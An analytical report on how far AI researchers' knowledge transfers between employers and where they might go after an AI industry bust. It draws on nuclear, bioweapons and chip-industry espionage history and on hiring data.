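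The criticism most relevant to the programmes' purpose is that some of the institutes receiving American aid were also working on Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, as members of Congress discovered in 2008. The US government had long argued that the plant was a cover for a weapons programme, which Iran denied. The Russian government had approved the institutes' work there. Grants could give a scientist a reason to refuse a private offer from Iran, but they could do little to stop the Russian government from exporting expertise.

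## How much can a researcher carry to a new employer?

North Korea could have got its Soviet-style missile engine from drawings, hardware or the Miass engineers, and outsiders still don't know which. The distinction matters at least as much for AI, because a company can secure its files but not what its former employees remember. A researcher who changes jobs might take published knowledge, tacit knowledge, algorithmic secrets, and files such as code or model weights.

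### What a researcher may take

A lot of knowledge about AI is published and available to everyone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 methods listed for its own model, and the other 12 came from papers that anyone could read.

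Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues. The sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). For example, a training engineer may sense from a few odd measurements that a run is about to fail, without being able to state a rule.

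Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a company generally can't isolate these secrets in a single file, as it can a model's weights. Traces of them exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a researcher could pass some of them on in a brief conversation.

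Files are the only one of the four that a new employer could use without understanding them. With a copy of a model's weights and enough chips, an employer could run the model at once, even if nobody there knew how to train one.

| What a person might take | Example | May they use it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | A training method from a conference paper | Yes |
| Tacit knowledge | A feel for which experiments are worth enlarging | Generally yes, as part of their skill |
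| Algorithmic secrets | An unpublished recipe for training data | No, even from memory |
| Files | Code, experiment logs, model weights | No, unless the owner has released them |

The last column gives the general position in the United States, where people may use their skills at a new employer but not their old employer's trade secrets. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a law firm's guide for AI companies by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, lists proprietary code, model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among such secrets. In practice the boundary is hard to draw. Someone who spent a year on an approach that failed won't try it again for a new employer, and a court might struggle to decide whether knowing that it failed is experience or a trade secret.

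Secrets also lose value over time. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, a blog post by an AI safety organisation, estimates how many months company insiders are ahead of the public. Its estimates are similar to the median view of the company staff the author asked, though nobody has done a proper survey. If they are right, many secrets would lose most of their value within a year or so of a researcher's departure, provided the rest of the field kept advancing. The post also warns that two months' worth of information could matter much more if progress sped up.

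### Why weapons know-how travelled badly

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could partly lose the ability to build nuclear weapons if designers retired without training successors. They drew on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with American designers. According to the version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, the designers said that a recruit with the right background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't. Interviewees thought the United States had only about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s.

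The founders of the Los Alamos laboratory had expected bomb design to be much easier than it was. In 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

Written plans did not save later atomic bomb programmes much time. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project, and had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. Britain is a better comparison for a researcher who changes employer, because several of its scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. The British copy also took longer than the original, and its design differed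 significantly.

These delays make know-how look harder to transfer than it is. Both countries had to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge of bomb design. The first test by each new nuclear country seems to have succeeded, so it must have been possible to recreate design skill. America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, failed in its first two tests in 1953 despite having access to Los Alamos's files, but it had deliberately chosen an untried bomb material. Some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress how much their judgement mattered. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

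In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis concludes, more moderately, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably won't stop it. He adds that manufacturers gradually build know-how into equipment. In the 1930s, a laboratory that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire a student of its inventor, whereas companies can now buy an accelerator ready-made.

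Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) explains why even programmes with experts could fail. It compares the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (discussed in Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo never produced a weapon capable of mass casualties. Iraq began with reasonably good scientists but soon replaced them with party loyalists, while the head of the South African programme diverted its resources for personal gain. The Soviet Union had far more money and expertise than either country, yet spent two decades failing to make weapons from genetically engineered agents. Secrecy and fragmentation kept one institute's successes from reaching the others.

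Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the necessary know-how belongs to teams that have worked together for years, so one recruit brings only part of it. Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, objects that she doesn't measure success consistently or explain how such a badly run Soviet programme achieved as much as it did. She replies that some directors worked around the system. That fits her view that management matters, but it makes the theory harder to test, because she can credit any success to a capable director after the fact.

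### Does AI know-how travel better?

AI researchers can recreate lost skills faster than bomb designers could. Perhaps one in 20 of the ideas that designers at Livermore proposed got a nuclear test. An AI researcher can often test an idea on a small model within days, and try again if it fails. A copied program is also identical to the original, whereas factories could never reproduce a nuclear weapon from its documentation without skilled workers to fill in the gaps.

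Some companies publish the methods behind their best models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama model that used superior chips and performed no better. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, but the company described the techniques that made the model efficient, so competitors could use them without hiring DeepSeek's staff.

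Researchers still seem to carry a good deal of knowledge that papers don't contain. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces the ideas behind nearly every important frontier model through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google's Brain laboratory. This suggests that ideas move with people, but they could also have spread through papers, which researchers at all these companies read. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses job records from 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023, and finds that the productivity gains that spread between companies as AI workers changed jobs were two to three times those from other IT workers. Most of these people had probably never worked on a frontier model, so the result shows that AI skills in general transfer well between employers, but not that frontier skills do.

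Running a very large training job resembles weapons design in that few organisations do it, each attempt is expensive, and a newcomer can't practise on a small machine.

### What an expert can do with eight chips

Barnett estimated how much computing the experiments in each paper used. Scher's figure that around half of the methods needed fewer than eight H100 chips comes from that study. A limit of roughly 10<sup>21</sup> total operations (FLOP), the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, would also have ruled out only about half of the methods.

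Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second for the arithmetic used in training. If the chips achieve 40% of that in practice, eight of them deliver:

*8 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second*

At that speed, some familiar jobs would take the following times:

| Job | Size in FLOP | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments behind the Transformer, the design that most language models use | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.5 hours |
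| Barnett's approximate halfway point | 10<sup>21</sup> | 3.7 days |
| Largest training run allowed by the draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 years |
| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 40 years |
| An assumed frontier training run | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5,000 years |

Finishing the frontier run in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s. At the 2025 price of roughly $250,000 for eight, the chips alone would cost about $4.6 billion.

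The 3.7 days leave out failed experiments, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported. Even if the true total were ten times higher, the work would take about five weeks. More seriously, he could not include secret methods from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left out methods for improving a model after its main training. Among new methods that needed a significant amount of computing, that amount was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical new method in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

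Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important advances help mainly at large scale. They took a small modern model, changed its components one at a time, and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas an earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut it by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

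To explain the gap, they let the factor by which a new method reduces the computing needed vary with scale. For most improvements this factor stayed about the same at every size they tested, but for the switch from older LSTM networks to the Transformer it grew. In their experiments the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 8 for an easy target and 29 for a harder one. Extrapolating to typical computing budgets for notable models in 2023, they estimated a factor of 352.

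They attribute a further 3.7-fold reduction in computing to a better rule for dividing it between a larger model and more training data. Because such reductions multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the Transformer and the new rule account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold improvement they could reconstruct. The exact figures are uncertain because their largest model had only 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

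Barnett's and Gundlach's results are compatible. Google researchers invented the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips, each much weaker than an H100, but the companies that later trained huge models benefited most from it. The rule about data, by contrast, took larger experiments to get right. OpenAI researchers got it wrong in 2020, partly because their experiments were too small, and Google's DeepMind corrected it in 2022.

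The corrected rule is that model size and the amount of training data should increase in equal proportion as computing grows. DeepMind published the rule, but if it had kept it secret, a departing employee could have revealed it in a conversation. A new employer with a large cluster would have gained several months of progress, while one with eight chips would have gained almost nothing.

An expert without a large cluster could therefore reproduce many published methods on small models, devise new methods, adapt models whose weights are public, and advise people who have more chips. They could not train a frontier model or be confident that a new idea would work in one. Scher notes, however, that it is not publicly known how much a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

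### What automation changes

AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. This makes skills that AI can supply, such as routine programming, less valuable.

Even tacit knowledge may become easier to copy. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that a language model can learn from experts' decisions, put their know-how into words and help teach it to novices. If this works for AI research, a laboratory's records could contain much of the judgement that only its staff now have. That would make the files more useful to a thief and reduce what a rival gains by hiring one researcher.

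Taken further, this argument implies that models and chips need guarding most. A model that could do AI research would contain more expertise than any single employee, and anyone with its weights could run as many copies as their chips allowed. Scher points out that AI systems, unlike researchers, are trivially easy to copy.

The opposing argument is that choosing well between ideas matters more when code is easy to produce and ideas are plentiful. A company can run only a few very large experiments, and small ones don't always show which ideas deserve them. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods would make small models worse but large ones better. Even if AI agents could test many more ideas on small models, they would not find these methods, so someone would have to judge which ideas were worth the expense of a large test. Scher wrote in 2026 that humans remained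 important in frontier companies' research, even as the companies worked to automate it.

Drawing on biology, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in a 2024 podcast described by George Mason University (2024) that new tools, including AI, don't remove the need for expertise because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. AI agents can now solve some of those problems themselves, so her argument is weaker for software than for laboratory work with living organisms.

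Both arguments may be right about different people. An engineer whose main skill is routine programming probably has less to offer a new employer now that AI writes most of the code, while a senior researcher who can tell which ideas are worth a large experiment may still be hard to replace. It is unclear how long that will last, though Scher expects the balance between human and AI researchers to shift substantially within several years.

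Automation could make a single recruit more useful to a new employer. The weapons programmes suggest that an expert who leaves a team loses much of what made the work possible. AI agents could now do some of the missing colleagues' work, such as writing code and running experiments, if the employer had access to capable models and enough chips to run them.

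## Who would hire AI researchers after a bust?

In 2026 many employers wanted frontier AI researchers, so most of the recent evidence describes people who chose to move, often for better pay. In a bust, thousands would be looking for work at once, while many of the same employers were cutting back.

### Rival laboratories

The best career data on frontier researchers come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks people through public information. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026. The count excludes managers and may miss some researchers, but 20,000 seems a reasonable rough estimate of the field's size.

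At least 60% of the people in these jobs who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to a direct competitor: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Since 2022, OpenAI's research and engineering staff had grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 research and engineering staff for each one who left.

If one laboratory failed, its rivals would probably compete for its staff. If investors abandoned the whole industry, those rivals, the most common destination for departing researchers, would all cut hiring at the same time. Some vacancies would remain as people left their jobs. Fortune (2025) cites figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire that put retention of staff hired over the previous two years at 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But fewer people would resign in a slump, because they would have nowhere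 better to go.

### Large technology companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have large incomes from other businesses, so they could afford to keep researchers through an AI slump, but they might not want to. Meta cut about 10% of its staff in May 2026 despite record revenue and profits, according to Klaric (2026) in *The Pulse*.

Meta's earlier cuts, in October 2025, are more relevant. The company cut about 600 AI jobs at its long-established research unit, FAIR, and in teams working on AI products and infrastructure. MarketBeat's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* reports that Meta spared its new superintelligence laboratory, which was still recruiting, and urged the people it dismissed to apply for other jobs in the company. There appear to be no public data on how many succeeded or where the rest went, but the cuts show that a company can dismiss some AI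 researchers while recruiting others.

Engineers have fared better than most technology staff. SignalFire (2026) found that hiring at 12 large technology companies was 25% below its 2019 level, but hiring of engineers was only 11% below. Since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, the share of engineers who specialise in AI or machine learning has grown by 39%. Much of that growth came from the boom, so it is weak evidence of demand after a crash.

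### Ordinary companies and defence

Technology companies made mass layoffs in 2022 and 2023, with Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone dismissing about 70,000 people. An analysis by Revelio Labs, a company that collects career data, found that 72% of tech workers laid off early in this period had new jobs within three months (cited in Fortune, 2022).

Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) found that the share of job-changing technology workers who left the industry rose from about half before mid-2022 to more than 60% by mid-2023. Education gained the most, and aerospace and defence, energy and finance also took larger shares. People who left technology earned 12% more in their new jobs, while those who stayed earned 18.6% more.

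These results look far better than the pay losses after the dot-com crash, but they include people who left voluntarily, and the wider economy was not in recession. Junior staff were also more likely than senior staff to leave technology. An experienced AI researcher might hold out for a job in the industry, as many aerospace engineers did in the early 1970s.

Some companies outside the tech industry were already important employers of AI specialists before ChatGPT. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces moves between companies from 2010 to 2022, using about 535 million employment records. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central US companies in this network. But hiring was becoming more concentrated. The top tenth of firms that hired AI workers took 73% of them in 2022,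 up from 56% in 2010.

The leading employers of AI workers also changed often. On average, about 73% of the most central American firms for AI workers kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% for other workers. New employers might therefore replace failed ones fairly quickly. But Li and colleagues identified AI jobs by keywords, so most of these workers had probably never trained a frontier model.

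A bank or retailer mainly needs people who can make existing models useful. SignalFire reports that the share of engineers who help customers install and use AI has risen by 30% since 2022. A frontier researcher could probably learn that job.

There is less evidence about defence. Revelio Labs' figures cover all kinds of technology workers and don't show how many went to build AI. Many defence jobs require citizenship and a security clearance, which would rule out part of an international workforce.

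### Quantitative finance

Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade securities, come closest to matching what AI laboratories offer. In September 2026 the hedge fund Citadel was extending its recruitment to AI laboratories, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push*. Davies's *Morning Coffee* cites a Bloomberg report that new hires with doctorates in fields such as machine learning could ask for up to $800,000 in their first year. The trading firm Jane Street pays AI researchers in New York $300,000 in salary alone, according to eFinancialCareers' *Jane Street's AI jobs have more going for them than $300k salaries*.

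The work can be similar too. McMurray reports in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that trading firms train their own language models and that several, including Optiver and Hudson River Trading, are building AI labs. In May 2025, the head of AI at Hudson River Trading publicly invited disillusioned OpenAI and Anthropic researchers to get in touch, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The following month, Anthropic hosted about 150 quantitative researchers at a Manhattan rooftop bar and urged them to leave Wall Street, according to Bloomberg Law's *Quants Earning Over $300,000 a Year Are Tempted by AI Startups* (2025).

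Trading firms can make money in turbulent markets, so an AI crash wouldn't necessarily stop them hiring. The number of jobs they have is probably a bigger constraint. There is no good count of openings, but even 500 hires, a very large intake for such selective employers, would be only 2.5% of the field.

### Start-ups and universities

Famous researchers had little trouble raising money in 2026. Nolan reports that David Silver left DeepMind, where he led work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three prominent colleagues to start Discovery Loop. Well-funded teams don't always stay together. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year and was reportedly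 returning to OpenAI.

Start-ups would offer few jobs after a bust, because they depend on the same investors. SignalFire found that hiring at early-stage start-ups peaked in 2022 at 71% above its 2019 level, then fell sharply in early 2023, along with hiring at large companies. By 2026 these start-ups were hiring 7% more engineers than in 2019, but their teams were getting smaller. SignalFire invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in presenting them as healthy.

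Universities have been losing AI researchers to companies for years. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a finding that 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A bust would make company salaries less tempting, and some researchers might be glad to return to universities. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, but then had to build products for Google.

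Universities can't create thousands of posts just because good candidates are available. Their budgets depend largely on governments, students and donors. Trading firms are one new source of money. They have been increasing their funding of academic research to compete for talent, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment*. Public research institutes have the same difficulty and could hire quickly only if a government paid for new posts.

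### Staff who may not need a job

Many frontier researchers own enough company stock, at least on paper, to stop working. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, these were worth close to $250 billion, or an average of more than $40 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

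That average is misleading because early employees own far more than recent ones. Cameron cites an estimate that nearly every employee became a millionaire, up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and 600 had more than $100 million.

Anthropic employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). They could sell further batches between December 15 and February 2, and the rest over the following year (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*). By the end of the second day, the price had already fallen from its opening $111.50 to $88.30.

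An employee who owned $10 million of shares at the offer price, sold 10% immediately and held the rest through an 80% fall in price would have $1 million in cash and $1.8 million in shares, before tax. Someone who started with $1 million of shares and did the same would have $280,000 in total. The first person could live without a salary for many years, while the second would probably need a job fairly soon. Options lose value faster than shares. Early options with an exercise price of $2.91 would still be worth something after an 80% fall, but those granted at close to $83 would be worthless.

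Staff at other labs may be more exposed to a bust. OpenAI has paid more in stock than its competitors and given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Anthropic's shares were publicly traded when OpenAI's were not yet, so OpenAI employees had fewer chances to sell.

Displaced researchers' wealth would give them choices that few laid-off aerospace engineers had. They could retire, finance their own companies or take badly paid university jobs. They could also wait for the industry to recover, though their specialised skills might go out of date.

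### Would chips become cheap or scarce?

Frontier AI researchers often need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, whereas a programmer laid off in 2001 could work on an ordinary computer. The price of computing will therefore affect which employers can use these researchers.

A bust could make chips much cheaper. Companies that had ordered too many, or had gone bankrupt, would sell them or rent them out at whatever price they could get. A typical new training method might need roughly 1,000 H100 chips by 2028, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. If the price fell by 80%, they would cost about $6 million, which a well-funded university department or small company might afford. The buyer would still have to pay for networking, electricity and cooling.

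Computing power could also become harder to get. Lenders might stop financing data centres, and manufacturers might make fewer chips. Laboratories short of cash might use most of their chips to serve paying customers, leaving few for experiments. A glut seems more likely at first, because the existing chips would still be there after share prices fell. Shortages could follow some years later if nobody replaced those chips.

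### Where 20,000 people might go

The dot-com crash offers a rough scenario. Of the people who worked in California's technology industry before the crash, about 25% later had jobs in other industries, 28% no longer appeared in the state's employment records and 47% were still in technology. If 20,000 frontier AI researchers split the same way, 5,000 would work in other industries, 5,600 would no longer appear in the records and 9,400 would still be in technology.

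The Californian shares mostly describe ordinary technology workers, including many who were never laid off, so they are not a forecast for AI researchers. State records also omit anyone who moves out of state, becomes self-employed or retires, so people "off the records" are not necessarily unemployed. Wealth might lead more AI researchers to drop off the records, but demand for their rare skills might keep more of them in technology.

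The result would also depend on the kind of bust:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mild slump | 10% lose their jobs, and 72% of them find work within three months, as in 2022 | 2,000 displaced, of whom about 560 are still looking after three months |
| One laboratory fails | It employs a tenth of the field, and its staff go where DeepMind's leavers went | 2,000 displaced, of whom about 1,200 join Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI (or similar rivals if one of these failed) |
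| Dot-com-style bust | Californian shares | 9,400 in technology, 5,000 in other industries, 5,600 off the records |
| General collapse | Everyone loses their job, and the shares for laid-off Canadian workers apply | 4,300 in technology, 11,200 in other industries, 4,500 with no paid job on record |

The failure of one laboratory looks manageable, because the other companies could absorb all 2,000 people by growing 11%. DeepMind's research and engineering staff has recently grown by 27% a year, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's have grown faster. After a general collapse, more than half the field would need jobs in other industries. That case is deliberately extreme, because at least some companies would keep a core team to run and maintain their existing models.

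### Would a bust make AI safer?

One view is that a bust would reduce the danger from AI. Companies would have less money for huge training runs, so capabilities would grow more slowly and safety researchers would have more time. Some displaced researchers could also move into safety work.

Rich former employees of AI companies could pay researchers to work on safety after a bust. Employing 1,000 people at Jane Street's salary of $300,000 would cost $300 million a year, not counting compute. If 600 people at Anthropic each have at least $100 million, together they have at least $60 billion. After an 80% fall in the share price they would still have about $12 billion, and 2.5% of that would cover the salaries for a year. However, donors whose money is in AI shares may be least willing to give just after a crash, when the most people need safety jobs.

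The opposing view is that companies short of money would cut safety teams first, because those teams bring in little revenue. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that Meta had parted with staff recruited from a safety start-up, who had joined only in late June (Jeon, 2026, iNews24, in Korean). Meta blamed a clash of working styles and said its safety work would continue. This supports the opposing view only weakly, because it shows that safety jobs can be insecure even during a boom, but not that they are the first to go when money runs out.

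SignalFire's figures are more worrying, though they don't cover safety teams. Since 2019, large technology companies have cut hiring of designers by 48% and of product managers by 39%, compared with 11% for engineers. Safety staff may do badly if managers see them as support for the engineers, but better if customers or regulators insist on their work. Evaluators who find faults that would put off customers probably have more secure jobs than researchers who study dangers from future models.

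A bust could also spread AI expertise among more companies, including some with weaker safeguards. Most of the people who went to banks or retailers would use and adapt existing models, which is less worrying than training new ones. Cheap chips would increase the danger. A frontier-scale run that needed $4.6 billion of H100s at 2025 prices would need about $900 million worth if prices fell 80%. Most companies still couldn't afford that, but more could than before, and the surviving laboratories could also buy more computing power with less money. Cheaper chips would therefore offset part of the slowdown that makes a bust look safer.

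## Would rival states or criminals recruit them?

Some displaced researchers would get job offers from abroad. Most of these offers would be legal, and many would be harmless. The worrying employers are rival governments, the companies they support, and criminals. Chipmaking has the longest record of this kind of recruitment because, like frontier AI, it depends on skills that few companies have.

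### What chip engineers took abroad

Japanese companies led the market for memory chips in the 1980s, and some of their engineers flew to South Korea at weekends to advise local firms for extra pay. When the Japanese companies later cut staff, South Korean and Chinese firms hired some of the people who left. Yoshitaka Sugita, who worked for SanDisk, Toshiba's partner in developing flash memory, copied Toshiba's research data before joining the South Korean company Hynix in 2008. A Tokyo court sentenced him to five years in prison in 2015. Hynix, by then called SK Hynix, had already paid Toshiba $278 million to settle a lawsuit.

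The best-known Taiwanese case concerns the expertise of one man, Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. He left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld a ban on his working for Samsung until the end of that year, but he had already worked there for about four years. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which began mass-producing a much more advanced generation of chips two years later. SMIC also had generous state funding and many other Taiwanese recruits, so it is hard to say how much he contributed to this progress.

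The closest precedent for a bust is the failure of Qimonda, a German maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. It went bankrupt in January 2009, after the financial crisis and a collapse in memory prices. In 2016 the Chinese city of Hefei helped to found ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which had no DRAM technology of its own. According to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), CXMT got a licence for many of Qimonda's patents, about 2.8 terabytes of its technical documents (by CXMT's own account), and some of its engineers. One of these was Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years developing memory technology at Qimonda and its predecessors. He could tell CXMT which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to turn a working laboratory memory cell into one that a factory could produce in volume, neither of which was in the patents or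 documents.

Qimonda's knowledge was still valuable seven years after its bankruptcy because the whole industry had moved to a similar cell design. AI secrets probably lose most of their value much sooner, at least while the field keeps advancing.

CXMT also needed a patient investor. Hefei's state funds paid 14.4 billion of the first phase's 18 billion yuan cost. The company made its first annual profit in 2025, when it shipped about 9% of the world's DRAM, but it still had accumulated losses of around 36.65 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion). Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the technology, the people or the money would have been enough alone.

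South Korean prosecutors say CXMT took much of its manufacturing process from Samsung. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap* (2026) describes leaked court documents that set out a 2016 schedule for getting Samsung's process recipe by September and recruiting its key engineers by October. The recipe covers 620 manufacturing steps and the equipment and materials they require. CXMT reportedly first tried to make the chips from its engineers' collective memory. That was probably not enough, since it also wanted the written recipe.

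One of the engineers, identified in court only as Jeon, had worked at Samsung for 28 years. In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison and found that the data he leaked was a "national core technology", according to Reuters. Jeon testified in August that CXMT's leaders had planned from the start to build on Samsung's recipe, and that the company had no research facilities when it was founded (Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*, 2026). He may have wanted to shift the blame to his bosses, but his account fits the schedule in the court documents.

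The recipe was cheap if these accounts are right. Yoo (2026), in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reports that Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the process. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* reports that Jeon received about $2 million. He was one of ten people charged, so the total paid was higher, but probably still a small fraction of what Samsung had spent.

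CXMT recruited these engineers from a healthy company, but people looking for work might also leak secrets. In a smaller case, the Seoul High Court in August 2026 upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who had leaked secrets about image sensors to Chinese companies while looking for a new job, including at a subsidiary of Huawei (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). After a bust, thousands of AI researchers would be trying to impress employers at the same time, and some might reveal too much in an interview without meaning to sell anything.

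### Chinese recruitment and DeepSeek's staff

China would be an obvious destination for some displaced AI researchers. Its best laboratories are close to the frontier, and many of its citizens work in American ones. A few prominent people have already gone back, in ordinary, lawful career moves. Wu Yonghui, who had worked on the Gemini models at Google, joined ByteDance in 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year.

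DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese company can get without many such people. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two more papers:

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
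| Authors with known employers or universities | 201 | 271 |
| Had only ever been at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Had ever been at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 people with American experience in the first study, 31 had spent only one year in the United States. Nine had stayed for five years or longer, and three of them were still there. In the update, 70.3% of authors who had moved between countries ended up in China.

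That last figure is a poor measure of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States, because anyone who writes papers for DeepSeek is likely to live in China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, tracked 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The AI boom gave them strong reasons to stay during that period.

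The DeepSeek data also contain errors. Zegart and Johnston took the career histories from OpenAlex, a database that matches publications to authors, and it places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, probably because it confused them with other people of the same name. Such mistakes tend to add foreign jobs that a researcher never had, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 54%. But some of the authors labelled data or did business and compliance work, so their careers are weak evidence of where China gets its researchers.

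### Open hiring by other countries

Governments in Europe and the Gulf recruit scientists openly. In May 2025 the European Union announced a €500 million programme to attract researchers in all fields from abroad. Abu Dhabi opened a university devoted to AI and hired Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, to run it. A former DeepMind researcher and two from Meta founded Mistral, France's best-known AI company.

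Taking such a job is usually innocent. It may even improve safety, if public institutions hire people who can test what companies build. The risk depends on what the new employer wants to develop and how well it protects the results. The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy and are buying large numbers of chips, but they have few experienced frontier researchers, so a few dozen recruits could make more difference there than in China.

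A bust could force many foreign researchers to leave the United States. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled jobs, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Finding a sponsor in that time would be hard if every laboratory were cutting staff at once. Chinese companies would be well placed to hire those who returned to China.

### The case of Linwei Ding

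The most important prosecution for AI theft so far is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputers (Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*).

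The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single computer. Work on this training infrastructure is the hardest part of frontier AI to practise elsewhere. The charges did not cover model weights. Nothing in the Justice Department's account of the trial suggests that Ding ever built the supercomputer he had promised.

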